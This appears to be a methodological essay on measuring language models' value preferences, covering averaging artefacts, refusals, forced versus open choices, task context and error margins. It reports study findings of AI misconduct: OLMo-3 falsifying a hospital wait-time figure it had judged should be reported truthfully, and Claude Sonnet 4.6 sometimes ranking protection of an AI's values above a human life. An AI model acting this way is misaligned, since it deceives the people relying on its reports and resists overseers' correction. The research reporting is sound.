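Averaging can produce a ranking even when none of the sets being averaged has one. Suppose a model judges the first of two violations to be worse with the following probabilities.

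| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty over cheating | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Cheating over disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Cruelty over disloyalty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

In set 1, cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than cruelty. Set 2 has the same cycle in the opposite direction. Averaging the two sets produces a consistent ranking of cruelty, cheating and disloyalty. Averaging can also turn two consistent rankings into a cycle, as can happen when individually consistent voters disagree. In the mixture test, pooling can help answers pass but can't make passing answers fail, because the average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings.

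The pooled rankings may still be meaningful. Averaging over the two orders is the standard way to remove position bias, and what remains could be a weak but real tendency that position had hidden. Four models would be unlikely to agree so closely by accident. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to justify, because it combines answers about different acts. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both order and severity, so their pooled result doesn't show which kind of averaging created the ranking. Averaging only over the two orders within each level of severity would help to separate the two effects.

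Even if the models do share a ranking, it might not be a ranking of principles. People had rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations at every level, so the models may only have judged that killing cats is worse than making a rude joke. That judgment would be sensible, but it would reveal little about how they value care and loyalty in general.

First-token probabilities may not match the answer a model would give after writing a few sentences. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning because they couldn't extract these probabilities after a model had reasoned, and they left out Claude because it doesn't provide them. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

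### Several rankings in one model

Cycles might also arise because one model contains several consistent rankings and answers from a different one each time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this with 50 Moral Machine characters, asking seven models which of two people should be sacrificed. The questions used four wordings, both orders and random labels. GPT-OSS 20B chose in a clear cycle, sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models, violations of a single consistent ranking remained even when the wording and order were fixed, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

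The researchers then estimated how many rankings it took to describe each model's choices. It took one for Gemma 4 31B, between about two and five for the other models, and between two and three for the human data. A single set of value weights could therefore describe choices in this task reasonably well for Gemma 4 31B but poorly for GPT-OSS 20B, which needed about four rankings.

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture, but they required an exact fit. This study allows for random answers and tests only whether several rankings predict new choices better than one, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The extra rankings are probably not always competing values. For two of the models, it took about four rankings to describe their answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer.

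### Dividing a choice among the words

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures how much of a choice comes from the attributes and how much from the rest of the prompt. Its current version covers four recent models whose weights are public. In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while flight B costs $350 and takes two. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.44 to 0.53. For Gemma 4 12B, inserting five blank lines lowered that probability from 0.92 to 0.59.

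Mohammadi divides the credit for an answer among the prompt's words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method replaces the words with underscores, restores them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the log-odds of choosing A. A word's credit is its average contribution over many random orders. Suppose "$200" alone adds 0.2, "costs" alone adds nothing, and the two together add 1. If the price is restored first, it gets 0.2 and "costs" gets 0.8. If "costs" is restored first, it gets nothing and the price gets 1. The average credit is 0.6 for the price and 0.4 for "costs".

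The two prices and two travel times received only 11% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer about the flights, counting influence towards either flight. The most influential part of the prompt was the "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B". Across the 16 versions of the flight question, the median share for prices and travel times ranged from 9% for Muse Glimmer to 38% for Gemma 4 31B.

Every model chose a flight with a probability above 0.9 when it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, so these shares don't mean that the models mostly ignored the flights. The share also depends on how the analyst divides the prompt. The flight question has 49 pieces, so four attributes with average influence would have a combined share of only 8%. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the attributes' median share was 19% when every word was a separate piece and 65% when all the other words were combined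 into one. The shares are also measured from a page of underscores rather than from a question a researcher might ask.

Comparisons between complete prompts are easier to interpret. Mohammadi made ten small edits to the flight question, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at". Raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 with all ten edits. An experiment that used only one of these wordings would have measured a real effect of price, but the effect would have been about a quarter smaller with the edited wording.

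For subtler influences, even the direction of the effect can depend on the wording. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200, which should make the price seem lower, in all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. The word made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 combinations, less likely in 429, and made no difference in 248. The average effect was almost zero. A researcher who tested just the original wording would have found that "only" works as intended. Repeating that prompt would not have exposed the problem, because an identical prompt gives the same probabilities every time.

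## Forced choices, open answers and deployment

In the flight question, as in most of the prompts so far, the model had to answer "A or B". A model that advises real people has more options. If someone asked which of two patients should get a kidney, it could refuse to say, suggest a coin toss, recommend a rule that treats both patients equally (such as first come, first served), or ask how ill each patient is. A forced choice removes these options, so it may produce a preference that the model would never act on elsewhere.

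### Dropping the refusals

Models sometimes refuse even when the prompt demands a choice. Researchers often leave these refusals out or repeat the question until the model picks an option. Both practices are harmless if the refusals are unrelated to the attributes, but otherwise they can change the AMCE.

| Charities in the task | Tasks | Refusals | Animal charity recommended | Arts charity recommended |
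|---|---|---|---|---|
| two animal charities | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| one of each | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| two arts charities | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Each kind of charity appears 100 times. The model recommends animal charities 40 times and arts charities 20 times, so helping animals raises a charity's chance of a recommendation by 0.20 compared with supporting the arts. If the researcher drops the 40 refusals, animal charities have 80 appearances left and arts charities have 40. The model recommends each kind in half of its remaining appearances, so the AMCE is zero. That is correct for the choices the model made, but it doesn't show that arts charities get half as many recommendations as animal charities.

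Real models show a similar pattern of refusals. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two organisations a user should donate to and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. All five refused more often when the question involved organisations they had ranked low in a separate test, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Refusals rose disproportionately when both organisations ranked low.

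Dropping refusals can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose every task is a choice between a young patient and an elderly one, and in half of the tasks the elderly patient is much more likely to survive the operation. The model picks the young patient when their chances are equal and refuses otherwise. With the refusals dropped, the AMCE of young against elderly is 1, the highest possible value, although the model never chose a young patient over an elderly one with a better chance of survival.

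The number of refusals limits how large the error can be. In a paired design with a share $r$ of refusals and an AMCE of $a$ among the remaining answers, a model that answered every question would have an AMCE between

$$(1-r)\,a-r\quad\text{and}\quad(1-r)\,a+r$$

Takemoto's first study excluded about 20% of Llama 2's answers because they picked neither case. If that rate applied to every attribute, a reported effect of 0.5 could correspond to anything from 0.2 to 0.6. But refusals may be concentrated in a few scenarios. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), only 4.3% of the main trials counted as refusals, but most of these came from two of the twenty dilemmas. Refusals could therefore distort the estimate for a particular attribute even when the overall refusal rate is low.

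A choice between two tedious tasks normally shows only which one the model finds less bad. Researchers can avoid this problem by making refusal one of the options. *Social Priors* (2026) describes an experiment on models' task preferences in which the model may also opt out. The analysis gives opting out a utility of zero, so a negative utility means that the model would rather opt out than do the task.

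### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models questions that earlier researchers had put to people. Two patients need the same kidney, and the respondent chooses between them. In the first experiment, the patients' attributes were age, drinks per day and number of dependants. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

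The second experiment tested priorities. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. The models and the 289 human participants agreed on the two best and the two worst profiles, but ranked the four in between differently. People tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

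Dickerson and colleagues compare the rigid models to a lexicographic rule, but the models would make the same choices if their top attribute only narrowly outweighed the others combined, as in the earlier example with three yes/no attributes. A smaller age gap, such as 50 against 55, might have distinguished the two possibilities.

The priorities also depended on carryover from earlier in the conversation. In the main experiments, the models could see their previous answers, as the human participants could remember theirs. When the researchers asked each question separately, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to always putting age first.

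Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it fairly often across the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose the third option, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

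If this were true of models in general, forcing a choice would barely affect the results, because models would hardly use the extra options. But *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports nearly the opposite. When one patient was responsible for their own illness, models overwhelmingly preferred to let chance decide, with or without extended reasoning. They chose the third option when it meant equal chances, whatever its wording. A coin flip also gives equal chances, so the meaning of the option can't explain why the two studies disagree. The choice of models might explain it, or the focus on blame, which could prompt a model to apply a rule about fairness.

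Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that many models choose such options when offered them. They asked 24 models to compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. In concrete dilemmas, some Llama models still mostly picked a side, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model almost never did.

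When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking of 16 values in the abstract comparisons correlated only weakly with its ranking in the dilemmas, at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and then discarded them. Forcing the model to choose between values it treated as roughly equal had apparently added noise to the ranking.

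When models could give neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This left few decisions for ranking the values, so part of the fall may be due to chance. But if a model answers "Depends" to nearly every dilemma when allowed to, a complete ranking of 16 values is largely a product of the forced choice.

### From a menu to an open answer

Models may also behave differently when they write open answers instead of choosing from fixed options. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConflictScope, a program built to compare the two. A researcher supplies a list of values, and the program writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. A language model then writes a message from an imaginary user in each scenario, and the tested model replies in its own words. The program ranks the values based on these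 replies.

Models gave more support to protective values, such as harmlessness, in multiple-choice questions, but shifted towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy, in open replies. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice ranking would therefore expect the model to be more protective than it is in conversation. This may be because an open reply can combine both values, for example by giving the user the information with a warning, while a multiple-choice question forces the model to choose between them.

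Liu and colleagues also found that they could partly adjust the priorities. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) brought the model's behaviour 14% closer to that ranking. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the gain was about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for six. In their own test with 16 values, giving a model its own stated ranking rarely helped and often made its choices less consistent with that ranking.

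Open answers are harder to score than a choice between A and B. *D2VBench* (2026) warns that annotators often disagree about whether a model's reasoning about values is reasonable, and therefore converts open questions into multiple-choice ones. This makes the scoring consistent, but it again limits the model to a fixed set of options.

Even with the same options, a model may choose differently when it is the one acting. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios written by Claude and GPT models, each in two versions. One version asks what a character should do, and the other puts the model in the character's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will get a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes, but the real average is 38. OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38. When put in Dana's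 place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same underlying Llama weights, showed no detectable gap. Whether a model's judgments predict its actions therefore depends partly on the later stages of its training, and a result for one model may not apply even to another trained from the same weights.

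Pairwise choices predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Slama and colleagues found that an organisation's position in a model's general ranking correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with how often the model recommended donating to it. But recommending a donation is itself a choice between two organisations, so this is a fairly easy test. They also told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular organisation. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to organisations they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear difference. Even for the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked organisations. The study found no effect on longer tasks that required using tools, but it had too little data to detect a small one.

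This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models don't write better essays for causes they prefer. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist with a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money.

One-off questions are also a weak guide to choices in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment when their preferences were estimated from standard one-off questions than when they were estimated from strategic games.

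One way to close the gap is to have models act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they picked. The models had stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This shows that a forced choice can measure something real about which tasks a model takes on, but researchers can't have a model carry out its choice in a dilemma about drowning strangers.

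### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

Models often make choices during a larger task, such as writing an article. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million pairwise choices, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no larger task (the neutral condition). They could reason briefly before choosing.

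The first experiment compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. Changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons (40% for matters of taste and 31% for matters of fact). The experiment also measured the effect of smaller changes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Change to the prompt or settings | Comparisons with a significant difference |
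|---|---|
| a different task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| a paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| a different temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce seven or eight significant differences in 150 comparisons, so there is no sign that temperature mattered. The study has no comparable figure for option order. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept only the decisions that were the same in both, about 80% of the total. The discarded decisions were probably the closest ones, and might have been the easiest for a new task to change.

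Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked Global North countries higher in the neutral condition and Global South countries higher when writing a video script. An experiment that used only neutral prompts would therefore exaggerate any general favouritism towards the North.

The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' study with 50 outcomes. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings for different tasks. Outcomes mostly swapped places with others of similar rank, and some kinds of outcome moved much more than others.

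| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank between two tasks | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival or values | 2.7 | 22% |
| More power for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

A shift of a few places in a model's ranking can matter a great deal. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When writing a video script, it did so for two regions. It never did so in the other three conditions, so a developer who tested only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

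Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's utility by the other's for pairs of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the influence of the task, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the task had no effect. The ratios also compare utilities measured from a baseline of "no change", so they aren't the numbers of lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculated.

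It is unclear whether the models' values changed or only their idea of what the user wanted. A model writing a video script speaks in the user's voice and may choose whatever a typical video maker would say. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters for predicting the scripts' content, but it is crucial for a claim about the model's own values. An AMCE from a neutral prompt is at best the effect under that prompt.

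### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also study what models do for real users instead of inventing tasks. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgement more than facts. To protect users' privacy, another Claude model read the conversations and listed the values in each reply. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the lists 98.8% of the time.

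The analysis found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Many others depended on the topic. For example, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude resisted the user's values in only 5.4% of conversations, a figure that includes outright refusals. Open conflicts between the model's values and the user's were therefore rare, although they are especially informative about priorities.

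These percentages are even less like value weights than AMCEs are. How often a value appears depends on two things:

$$P(\text{appears})=P(\text{relevant})\times P(\text{appears if relevant})$$

Clarity appeared in 16.6% of conversations. Suppose 2% of them involved a risk of harm, and Claude put preventing harm first every time. Clarity would still appear about eight times as often as harm prevention, so it would seem more important even though Claude gave it lower priority whenever the two conflicted. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by making every attribute relevant in every task.

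The conversations also can't show what caused a value to appear. People who ask for relationship advice differ from people who ask for help with code in what they want, how they write and which values they express, so some of the values in Claude's replies may come from the user. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, its reply contained the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues didn't record who mentioned the value first. An experimenter could send the same request with and without the user's statement of a value and measure the difference. Experiments can also test a model before its release, when there are no conversations to study.

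An experimenter has to decide in advance which attributes to vary, and usually guesses how often they occur together. Real conversations show which problems people bring to a model and how often, and they include things nobody thought to test. Huang and colleagues found a few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations. These values were concentrated in particular tasks and led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

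## Summaries that the data can support

Researchers can learn a lot about a model from vignette experiments without treating the average effects as the weights it gives to each attribute. They mainly need to report the separate results that each average combines.

### When a model passes on what it knows

Suppose a model assisting an employee comes across information that a colleague would want. The researchers vary two attributes: whether someone will be harmed if the model keeps quiet, and whether the employee has asked for confidentiality. They record how often the model discloses the information.

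| | No request | Request for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Harm | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If all four kinds of case are equally common, the AMCEs are

$$\text{harm: }\frac{(0.95-0.30)+(0.90-0.05)}{2}=0.75$$

$$\text{request: }\frac{(0.05-0.30)+(0.90-0.95)}{2}=-0.15$$

Someone who saw only these two numbers might write:

> The model gives preventing harm five times as much weight as keeping a confidence.

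But the ratio of five depends on the researchers' decision to include harm in half of the cases. A request lowers disclosure by 0.25 when nobody is at risk and by only 0.05 when somebody is. In an office where 2% of cases involve harm, the average effect of a request would be

$$0.98\times(-0.25)+0.02\times(-0.05)=-0.246$$

If half of the employees still ask for confidentiality, the effect of harm stays at 0.75 and the ratio falls to about three. If harm is present in 90% of cases, the ratio is almost eleven. The ratio changes even though the model behaves identically in all three settings. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the same point about uncivil messages, which might do great damage in a civil conversation but almost none in one that is already uncivil.

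A request reduces disclosure less in harmful cases than in harmless ones, whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. It divides the odds of disclosure by about eight in harmless cases and by about two in harmful ones.

The AMCEs also leave out how often the model discloses anything. In the office with 2% harmful cases, it would disclose the information 19% of the time, and about nine in ten of these disclosures would be in harmless cases. An employer might care about this more than about either effect. A defensible summary therefore gives the rates themselves:

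When nobody was at risk, the model disclosed the information in 30% of cases without a request for confidentiality and in 5% with one. When silence would have caused harm, it disclosed the information in 95% of cases without a request and in 90% with one. If the same rates applied in an office where silence would cause harm in 2% of cases, a request would lower disclosure by about 25 percentage points on average.

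A reader with a different mix of cases can use the four rates to calculate the right average for that mix.

Real disclosure rates can vary even more. *RealityTest* (2026) examines whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. In text conversations, they did so 17% of the time in dating scenarios and 72% of the time when the AI was collecting information. The wording of the question also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed more often than any other model tested, but did so only 40% of the time in response to the least effective questions.

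### What a study should report

Each item in the table guards against an error that an AMCE alone makes easy.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact quantity, including the model version, prompt, settings and pairing of profiles | Comparing effects that measure different things, such as the boat's age effects of 0.25 and 0.5 |
| The profile distribution | Applying an average to a different mix of cases |
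| Marginal means | Mistaking a disagreement about the reference level for one about another level |
| Conditional effects for the attributes that matter | Mistaking opposite effects that cancel out for indifference |
| Direction in matched pairs | Getting the sign wrong, as with the five voters |
| Intensity when attributes conflict | Mistaking a narrow priority for an absolute one |
| The share of wordings and contexts in which the direction holds | Mistaking a habit of choosing one label for a preference |
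| Trade-off rates with their uncertainty | Using a ratio of AMCEs as an exchange rate |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | Interpreting weights from a formula that describes the choices badly |
| Refusals, broken down by attribute level | Overlooking the cases in which the model declined to choose |

Marginal means are especially useful when the respondent judges one case at a time. If every rate in the disclosure table were 0.05 lower, neither AMCE would change, but the marginal means would show that the model disclosed less often. In a forced choice between two profiles, the average rate is always 0.5, so marginal means contain no information about the overall level.

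*Governing Artificial Intelligence* is a good example of reporting conditional results next to an average. Pooled across seven countries, respondents preferred international to national regulation of AI, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. The pooled respondents also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, but this preference came from four of the seven countries, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

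In the example, matched pairs that differ only in the request show that it lowers disclosure whether or not there is harm, which gives the direction of its effect. The cases where harm favors disclosure and the request opposes it show intensity, and the model disclosed in 90% of them. This figure applies only to harm as serious as the harm in the experiment, so the researcher should also test smaller harms.

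A researcher can report how widely the direction of an effect holds by estimating the effect separately for each combination of wording and context. The summary then gives the share of combinations with a clear effect in one direction, the share with a clear effect in the other, and the share with no clear direction. The researcher needs to vary the context as well as the wording. Trhlik and colleagues found that a paraphrase rarely changed Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons of countries, but with that paraphrase used throughout, results still differed significantly between writing tasks in 31 of 60 comparisons.

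A trade-off rate makes sense only if the model responds sensibly to the attribute in the denominator. Baig and colleagues decided in advance to express effects in dollars only if the chance of a recommendation fell steadily as the price rose from $129 to $189 and then $249. Even then, the rate can be very uncertain. Suppose an amenity has a coefficient of 2 and price has a coefficient of −1 per $100, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval for the price coefficient runs from −1.784 to −0.216, so the amenity could be worth from about $110 to $930, even if its own coefficient were known exactly.

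When the data don't support a trade-off rate, researchers can compare the effects of changing attributes from one stated level to another. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that involving a human in the decision raised a hiring system's chance of being chosen by 0.272, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 0.285. They say the two changes moved choices by about the same amount, and add that differences between such effects "are not marginal rates of substitution".

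Held-out choices should come from scenarios and wordings that were not used to fit the formula. If a researcher asks about each scenario ten times and sets aside two of the answers for testing, the formula is fitted and tested on the same questions. High accuracy would then partly reflect the model's tendency to give the same answer when a question is repeated.

### Asking one respondent everything

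Bansak and his co-authors pointed out that people answer too few questions to reveal what share of voters prefer an attribute. With eight two-level attributes and independently drawn profiles, only one task in 256 compares two candidates who differ only in gender, so most people who complete twenty tasks never see such a pair.

A researcher can ask a model about all 128 matched pairs for gender, one for each combination of the other seven attributes. Asking about each pair 20 times in each order takes 5,120 calls. The researcher can then report the share of combinations in which the model prefers the woman. For a single model, this is the counterpart to the share of voters who prefer the woman. If the model is cheap to run, the researcher can even ask about all 32,640 possible pairs of different candidates.

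The closer the model's choices are to an even split, the more repetitions are needed to show which option it favors. If it picks the woman 80% of the time, twenty answers are usually enough. If it picks her 55% of the time, it takes about 380 answers to rule out an even split with 95% confidence.

Repeating a prompt only reduces the uncertainty from random sampling. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. This produced a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000, and would have done so however bad the scores were.

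*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to compare repetition with other ways of using the same effort. In the simulation, three language models rate how appropriate 120 written requests are, using four wordings of the same instructions and five repetitions. One model's repeated ratings under one wording agree almost perfectly. The generalizability coefficient, a stricter measure, is the share of variation in the average ratings that comes from consistent differences between the requests rather than from the particular wordings, models and repetitions.

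| Design | Ratings per request | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| one wording, one model, once | 1 | 0.74 |
| one wording, one model, five times | 5 | 0.78 |
| four wordings, one model, once each | 4 | 0.84 |
| two wordings, two models, once each | 4 | 0.88 |
| four wordings, three models, once each | 12 | 0.93 |

With Kishore's figures, even endless repetition of one wording with one model would raise the coefficient only to 0.80. Part of the remaining error comes from differences between models, which don't count as error if the claim is about one model. For such a claim, repeating one wording endlessly would give 0.91, while asking once in each of four wordings would give 0.96. *GYROval* cites an analysis in which increasing the repetitions from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

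Averaging over more wordings and models doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making all the models favour longer requests. The models' average ratings still agreed closely with the human ones, and only a separate check for length revealed the bias. A moral experiment could have the same problem if every model used age as a proxy for remaining years of life.

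Comparisons between models may be more stable than the results for any one model. In the *GYROval* study, twenty models kept a similar order across roles and topics even when their absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. This dependence accounted for about 59% of the random variation in safety scores. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, though with five models its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Researchers who rank models therefore need to check that the ranking holds across settings.

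### Margins of error for a single model

With a single model, the sampling unit is usually the scenario, because the researcher wants to know how the model would respond to other scenarios of the same kind. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it also accounts for which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Two models' accuracy can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

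Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how repetition affects the margin. If a model answers $n$ independently drawn scenarios $K$ times each, the variance of its average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's average answer to a scenario, which varies between scenarios, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of repeated answers to the same scenario. Repeating each scenario more times shrinks only the second term.

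Suppose a model answers 50 scenarios 100 times each, and its choice probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the scenarios. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The correct margin, which accounts for the repeated answers to each scenario, is about 8 points. In a real reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

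Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the same example, a temperature of zero would turn every choice probability into 0 or 1 and triple the variance between scenarios. Using token probabilities removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behaviour.

Studies should therefore cluster standard errors by scenario, with every repetition, order and wording of a scenario in the same cluster. If all the scenarios use the same few prompt templates, the template is a second source of shared error. Clustering by template as well would be correct in principle, but it is unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 clusters, and notes that with 11 to 20 a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time. A study with four templates should report results for each one separately and limit its claims to those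 four, or generate many more template wordings.

Another option is a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at more than one level to see how much the result varies. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses one that first redraws the separately trained versions of a model and then the test items. A researcher with many wordings could redraw wordings and scenarios in a similar way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats prompts, temperatures, models and judges as sources of error, although most studies treat them as implementation details.

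To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same scenarios and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

#### Showing that an interaction is small

An interaction may be non-significant only because the experiment was too small to detect it. To claim no important interaction exists, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She decides the largest interaction she would consider negligible, for example 0.05 in either direction, and checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that range.

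Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used this test to see whether job seekers valued safeguards more when a hiring system made more mistakes. As wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the change in the effect of a bias audit passed with a limit of 0.05, and the change in the effect of being able to appeal passed even with a limit of 0.03. The effect of human involvement fell by 0.046, and this change failed the test because its interval extended beyond 0.05. It would have passed with a limit of 0.07, so researchers should set the limit before they see the data. The limit also applies to only one scale, so an interaction that is negligible in percentage points could be considerable in log-odds.

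These tests need a lot of data. If each scenario appears in only one of the four combinations of two attributes and choice rates are near 50%, it takes about 1,100 scenarios per combination to make the interval narrow enough for a limit of 0.05, even if the estimated interaction is exactly zero. The number is usually lower if the model answers all four versions of every scenario, because much of the variation between scenarios then cancels out.

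Searching for interactions creates the opposite risk of finding ones that don't exist. Nine attributes form 36 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average if there were no interactions. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* notes that a joint test of all the interactions can also be unreliable with many interactions and a small sample. Researchers can limit the problem by naming a few important interactions in advance and correcting for the number of tests.

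#### When to stop

Researchers can easily keep collecting answers from a model until an effect becomes significant, but this makes false positives more likely. Molitor and colleagues simulated this with respondents who chose at random, so that every true effect was zero. They ran an ordinary significance test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. In about 35% of simulations, at least one of these tests was significant.

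Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, designed to have a 95% chance of all containing the true effect. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but researchers can look at the results as often as they like. In the simulations, this approach kept false positives below 5%. Researchers can stop when the interval excludes zero, when it is narrow enough, or when both are true. To show that an effect is negligible, they need a narrow interval.

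The method assumes that the number of independent units keeps growing. In an experiment on one model, each new unit should be a newly drawn scenario. A thousand more answers to the old scenarios would enlarge the data set without adding any units.

### A weak, a moderate and a strong claim

Hung and colleagues found that their simulated participants matched overall patterns better than individual choices, and concluded that the evidence required depends on the claim. The same applies to claims about a model's own preferences, where results that support a modest claim may not support a stronger one.

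The disclosure experiment could lead to claims of three different strengths. The extra figures in these examples are invented. A weak claim describes an average effect:

> In an even mix of the four kinds of case, a request for confidentiality lowered this model version's disclosure rate by 15 percentage points on average (95% interval: 12 to 18).

To support a claim about an attribute's average effect on a model's answers, a researcher needs to assign attributes at random, use a fixed and documented model version, base the margin of error on scenarios, and count refusals. If the model picks from labelled options, the researcher also has to balance the labels and positions. The claim holds even if the attributes interact or the model has no stable ranking of outcomes. Kishore recommends recording the model version and access dates and keeping the raw answers, since companies update their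 models without notice.

A moderate claim describes a preference that holds across situations:

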